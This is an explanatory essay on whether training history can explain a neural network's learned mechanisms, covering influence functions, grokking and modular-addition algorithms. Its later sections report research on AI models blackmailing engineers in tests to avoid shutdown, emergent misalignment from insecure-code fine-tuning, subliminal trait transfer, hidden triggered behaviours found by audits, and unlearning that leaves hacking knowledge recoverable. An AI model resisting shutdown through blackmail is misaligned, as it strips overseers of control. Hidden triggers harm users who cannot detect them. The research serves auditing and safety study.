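Biologists have argued for decades about how such explanations relate. In *Tinbergen's four questions*, Nesse (2018) writes that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr divided biology into the study of how mechanisms work and the study of why organisms are the way they are. Mayr's example was a warbler that left his porch in New Hampshire on 25 August to fly south. A physiologist would explain the departure by what triggered it in the bird that night. According to *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, Mayr's evolutionary explanation is that ancestors with the same inherited behaviour reproduced successfully.

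In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, expanded Mayr's two questions to four. All four apply to the output weight of −2 in the "exactly one" network.

| Tinbergen's question | About the warbler | About the weight of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What sets off the flight? | It cancels the 2 that h1 passes on |
| Development | How does the behaviour form as the bird grows up? | A hundred training steps moved it from −1 |
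| Evolutionary history | Which earlier behaviours did it come from? | Engineers arrived at layers of ReLU units by improving earlier designs |
| Survival value | How does it help the bird to reproduce? | It lowers the error when both inputs are on |

Training doesn't fit neatly into one row. It resembles development because it gradually changes a single network, and it resembles evolution because it keeps whatever lowers the loss. Biologists group development with mechanism because it happens within one lifetime, so we can't tell from the analogy alone whether training belongs with mechanism or with evolution.

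According to *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, the evolutionary theorist David Haig argues that debates about Mayr's terms confuse two contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes and one between mechanism and function. How a trait arose and what it is for are different questions, and a trait can have a history in which natural selection played no part. A training explanation likewise gives a history (the training steps) and something like a function (what the loss rewarded), but it can still leave out the mechanism.

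Tinbergen thought a full understanding needed answers to all four questions, as *On aims and methods of psychiatry* recounts. *More on how and why* argues for dropping Mayr's vocabulary but still insists on keeping cause, function and history apart.

### Whether one answer can do the work of the other

Someone who favours training explanations can accept that the two questions differ and still argue that explaining the training makes explaining the weights unnecessary. The linear network is the best evidence for this. If you know the task and know that training has finished, you can work out the output for every possible input without looking at the weights. If you also know that the starting weights were small, you can work out how similar the hidden layer's representations of any two inputs are. Only a rotation of those representations remains unknown, and it doesn't affect the output,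 so there is arguably nothing left worth explaining.

The same theory covers every network trained this way. It also predicts what would happen with other data, which an explanation of one network's weights can't do. With a comparable theory for language models, an engineer could predict the effect of a change to the training text before spending money on it.

This proposal works only if training leads to one mechanism, apart from differences that don't matter, and the theory identifies that mechanism. The first condition has some support. Theiss and colleagues describe circumstances in which a small non-linear network can compute its function with only one pattern of similarity, and Simon and colleagues cite many studies in which separately trained models developed similar representations. But how similar the representations look depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

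The first evidence against the proposal comes from the two families of "exactly one" networks. They had the same task, architecture and learning rule, but they give different outputs for inputs that the task never included. You can tell which family you have only from the weights. Networks with different histories can also share a mechanism. A textbook author wrote down output weights of 1 and −2, and a hundred steps of gradient descent arrived at almost the same numbers. The −2 cancels the 2 in both networks, and you could explain how without knowing where either set of weights came from.

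The same gap could matter a great deal in a language model. The well-meaning model and the scheming one in Gao's argument may have received the same reward at every step, in which case no one could tell them apart from the reward alone, however well they understood it.

A defender could add the random starting weights and the order of the data to the training explanation. Together with the code and the data, these determine the finished weights, apart from rounding differences between computers. But for a large non-linear network, the only known way to find out which weights result is to run the training again, which only produces another copy of them. Similarly, perfect play in Go has a short description that nobody can use.

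The proposal works well for someone who wants to build networks or predict how a training run will go, and the successes of learning mechanics support these uses. An auditor can't yet use it to predict what a particular finished model will do with a strange prompt. Whether that will ever be possible depends on how much the mechanisms in realistic networks can vary under the same training. Researchers can measure this by training many copies of a network from different starting points and comparing the mechanisms inside them.

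## What training history reveals about a finished network

Anyone who trains a network can keep the data, the random seed and copies of the weights from different points in training. Researchers use these records to find out which examples caused a behaviour, when a mechanism formed, and whether another run would have produced the same mechanism. They can check many of the answers by retraining the network or looking inside it, which lets them test the proposal to explain a network's training instead of its weights.

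### Estimating what one example did

The surest way to find out what a training example did is to leave it out, train the network again and compare. Doing this for every example would take millions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The influence of a training example z on the loss for another text z′ is

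influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the list of slopes of the loss on z, one for each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which shows how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The slopes for z show which way this example pushes the weights. H⁻¹ turns that push into a movement, which is longer in directions where the slopes of the training loss change slowly and shorter where they change quickly. The slopes for z′ turn the movement into a change in the loss on z′. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the expected rise in that loss if z had been left out, so a positive influence means z helped reduce it.

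Suppose a model has one weight, w, and outputs w for every input. We train it on 100 numbers with an average of 3, using half the squared error as the loss, and w settles at 3. To estimate how much a 6 in the training data helped the model predict a new number, 5, we estimate how much the loss on the 5 would rise without the 6. The slope of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3 for the 6 and 3 − 5 = −2 for the 5, and the Hessian is 1, so the influence is 6. Dividing by the 100 training examples gives a predicted rise of 0.06. When we remove the 6 and retrain, w falls to 2.97 and the loss rises by 0.061. But if the training data had been just 1, 2 and 6, the predicted rise would have been 2 and the real rise 4.1. The estimate is only good when removing the example hardly changes the weights.

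For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods. GradSim ignores the Hessian and only checks whether the two lists of slopes point in similar directions. TrackStar estimates the Hessian from how slopes vary across examples. K-FAC, in theory the most faithful of the three, builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices.

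The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where any small change to the weights would increase the loss, but language models usually stop training well before that. With the standard corrections for this, the formula estimates something slightly different from how the network would have turned out without the example.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied a version of K-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential texts mostly shared words with the output in small models, but were more often related to it in theme in large ones. Yet a text's influence fell almost to zero when the team reversed the order of its key phrases. Retraining models of that size to check these patterns wasn't practical.

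### Checking the estimates by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used much smaller models, which were practical to retrain. They chose a grammatical pattern, such as one that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". They trained one model on a large collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that their filter had matched to the pattern. They kept the test sentences that only the first model got right, since it had presumably learned to handle those from the removed sentences. A good method should rank the removed sentences as the most influential. The table gives the share of the top ten that contained the right pattern or fact, for the best method in each case.

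| What the model had learned | Share of top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed collection of text | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were more loosely relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". Still, an ordinary keyword search found only sentences with the right pattern for "himself", so influence functions aren't always better than much simpler tools.

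Facts seem hard to trace to training sentences for a deeper reason than poor approximations. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that named only one. Only 261 of the learned facts disappeared. The filter will have missed some sentences, and the model could have guessed some answers correctly because the test was multiple-choice. But many facts may not depend on any small group of sentences.

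The problem also occurs in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which a document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) links poor results to distracting text and to many documents containing the same information.

Changing what the formula measures may help. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any smooth measure of behaviour in place of the loss on a text. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Kowal and colleagues found the usual version turned up examples related to the general subject of a question, while measuring a concept inside the network led more directly to the examples behind a particular trait.

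The standard check on all these methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. Researchers train the model on random subsets of the data and predict each result by adding up the influence of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, so 1 means the predicted order was exactly right and 0 means it was no better than chance.

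In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) used this score to test MAGIC, a method that avoids the Hessian by working backwards through the actual training steps. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on web text mixed with made-up arithmetic problems. These included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying, which is what the models were tested on.

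MAGIC failed over a full training run. The running total it calculates scores from grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and a standard 32-bit number can't go above about 10³⁸. Nearly half the scores came out infinite or undefined. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17–0.22, which could easily be chance. But over stretches of 100 steps, the larger model's scores reached an LDS of 0.86–0.99. We can therefore measure a block of text's effect over the next hundred steps quite precisely, but not yet its effect on the finished model.

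Even the good scores apply to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new rankings of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old ones. The kinds of data that mattered were much more stable. Deleting the worked examples left the model unable to solve any of the 200 test problems, while deleting the same amount of random data left it solving 148. The worked examples had the same layout as the test, which may explain some of the effect. Knowing which kinds of data matter is useful for choosing what to train on, but it doesn't help much in finding where a model got one particular claim.

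Adding up scores also assumes that each example has much the same effect whatever else is in the data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on small models in which the same examples had almost no effect in one training set and a large effect in another.

### When a mechanism formed

Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113. It memorised its training pairs early, then got new pairs wrong for thousands of epochs before its loss on them suddenly fell. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Since Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network uses, they could look for them in the saved checkpoints. Two of their progress measures are the loss with only those frequencies kept and the loss on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed.

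| Epochs | What the measures showed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The frequencies took over more and more of the work, but new pairs were still wrong |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and the loss on new pairs fell sharply |

The mechanism had been growing for 8,000 epochs before the test loss suddenly improved, so someone watching only that loss would have dated the mechanism much too late. This is about as good as evidence on timing gets, because the measures track a mechanism that researchers had already found in the weights. For the same reason, we can't use these measures on a network that nobody has explained.

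The local learning coefficient can be calculated without knowing the mechanism. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many settings of the weights work equally well. Consider all the settings near the trained weights whose loss is higher by less than some small amount ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this region:

volume ∝ ε^λ (leaving out a logarithmic factor)

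The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w1² + w2², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with an area of π·ε, so λ is 1. More generally, a plain bowl in d dimensions gives d/2. In a single strand of the linear network from the previous section, any two weights with w1·w2 = 3 are equally good, so the region is a thin band along a curve. Its width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. 2λ is therefore a rough count of the weights that the loss effectively fixes. For the strand, that count is one, although it has two weights.

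To estimate λ, researchers let the weights wander randomly near their trained values and measure how much the loss rises:

λ ≈ (n / ln n) · (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of training examples. The answer depends somewhat on how far the weights can wander.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this number during the training of a small two-layer transformer in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They used its curve to divide training into stages, some of which were hard to see in the loss. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer phrases. It then developed attention heads that look at the previous token, and finally "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Such a head could complete "Aunt" with "Sally" in the earlier example.

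Hoogland and colleagues confirmed the last two of these stages by measuring where the heads attend. With the coefficient alone, they could have told only that something had changed. They could identify the change because induction heads were already well known. A new kind of mechanism in a large model would be harder to recognise.

A mechanism can also move within a network after it forms. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced circuits for simple tasks through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The circuits appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Later in training, other attention heads sometimes took over the same jobs, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. You can therefore use the training record to predict roughly when an algorithm will appear, but you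 still have to search the finished network to find where it is.

### One recipe and several mechanisms

Networks that learn the same addition task don't all use the clock algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second one, which they called the pizza algorithm, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). It also places the numbers round a circle, but instead of adding the angles of a and b, it starts by taking the point halfway between them. The midpoint's direction still depends on a + b, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are, which multiplies the clock algorithm's score by an extra factor:

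pizza score for answer c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Modulo 113, both 75 + 75 and 100 + 50 equal 37. With the simplest frequency, k = 1, the clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums. The pizza algorithm gives it 1 for 75 + 75 but only 0.18 for 100 + 50, so other frequencies have to make up the difference. The score is lower because 100 and 50 are almost opposite each other on the circle, which puts their midpoint near the centre.

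Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could decide which of two algorithms a network learned, and some networks used both at once. All of these networks could get the answers right, so you couldn't tell from accuracy which algorithm a network used. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the two algorithms as versions of a single, more abstract one, which I don't think conflicts with these findings.

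The abstract version is enough to predict which sums a network will get right, but to predict its scores or edit its weights, you need to know which of the two it uses.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT to predict whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

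D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google called this problem "underspecification" in 2020 and found it in medical, image and language models. In one experiment, 50 image classifiers differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs typically varied by about a tenth of a percentage point, but on pixelated ones it varied by more than two points.

There is also evidence that much recurs across training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs of small language models with different seeds, most of which developed in very similar ways. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that autoencoder features from two one-layer transformers matched much better than the neurons did. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that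 consistently fired on the same inputs. Many of those neurons had clear interpretations. An account of training could explain what recurs, but most individual neurons seem to be specific to one run.

### Insecure code and misaligned answers

Knowing the training data can do little to explain a model's behavior, even after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. This should be the easiest case, since someone can read all the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

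Secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the result, and the apparent intention behind them seems to matter.

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Other data can also cause it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that these percentages shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The same paper says the reason for such broad generalisation is still contested.

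The leading explanations involve something already in the model before fine-tuning. Using sparse autoencoders, Wang and colleagues found "misaligned persona" features that can steer a model into or out of the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this idea more strictly. The experimenters chose a set of directions in the original model before any fine-tuning, so the misaligned models couldn't influence the choice. Removing these directions from a fine-tuned model's activations eliminated the misalignment, but removing them from the weight updates did not, so fine-tuning can evidently reach the same persona through other weight changes.

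Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted a model's detailed alignment scores after fine-tuning from its activations before fine-tuning. This is progress towards predicting what training will do. But the predictions use the starting model's internals, so explaining a fine-tuned model by its training has to include the starting model's trained weights, which nobody can explain yet.

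### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found a case where reading the training data doesn't help explain what a model learned. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning.

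The mathematics of gradient descent explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·Δ, where J is the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step to reduce that difference moves the student's weights by

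step = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ

Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher:

Δᵀ · step = η · |J·Δ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough training step on the teacher's text never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The argument depends on both models starting from the same weights. In the experiments, the teacher's preference generally didn't pass to students built on a different base model.

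This is a training explanation at its best because it covers every trait and every dataset without anyone examining a neuron. But we can't use it to predict which traits will transfer strongly. Schrodi and colleagues later traced much of the transfer to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer.

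Comparing the model before and after training reveals the preference fairly easily. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the tokens whose scores rose most during fine-tuning. For a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers, these tokens included "cats", "kitten", "kitty" and "furry".

### Changing the training to change the behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this came mostly from a gap in the safety training, rather than from something in the training that had rewarded it. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model using tools on its own. They think the model fell back in that unfamiliar situation on what it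 had learned from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

One piece of evidence is that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name. The team also added different kinds of training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests.

| Added training | Tokens | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
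| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembles the tests much less than the other data does, but a small amount of it worked just as well. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

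These results are strong evidence that explanations based on training history can be useful without an account of the weights. The team identified a plausible cause from the training history, changed the training and got better behaviour. But they describe several of the results as surprising and tried many versions of the data, so they had no theory that could predict the numbers. Training on scenarios close to the tests also improved the test scores without improving the results of held-out audits. To a developer who looked only at those scores, the training record would have seemed to explain a success that was mostly confined to the test.

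The order of training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning and found that they could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had trained on just before. An auditor who has only the fine-tuning data is therefore missing part of what caused a model's values.

### Comparing neurons before and after

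An auditor with a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can combine training history with a study of the network's internals, because comparing the two models narrows down where to look. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the differences between the models' activations on the first few tokens of random text were enough to show what a narrow fine-tuning had been about.

Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in this way in models that included cases of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. A description of a neuron in the original model should therefore still be useful to an auditor after fine-tuning.

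凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, gives the results of a blind audit. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 68 small add-ons to a model without knowing what any of them had been trained to do. Of these, 58 had hidden behaviours, and it audited each of those three times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
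| Outputs and the main directions of change | 61% |
| Outputs, directions of change and neurons | 75% |

One add-on made the model talk about Israeli food, but only if the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, yet the auditor with access to neurons identified it all three times. Knowing how the model had changed contributed more to the overall improvement than reading its neurons, though the neurons also helped a good deal. The same model also graded the audits, with access to the correct answers, so it would be worthwhile for people to check the grades.

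Going by their training history, the models that had gone through unlearning should have forgotten how to attack computer systems, and some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers, instead of asking for a letter, 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

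In several of these models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. For two of the unlearning methods, removing a single direction of change from the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.
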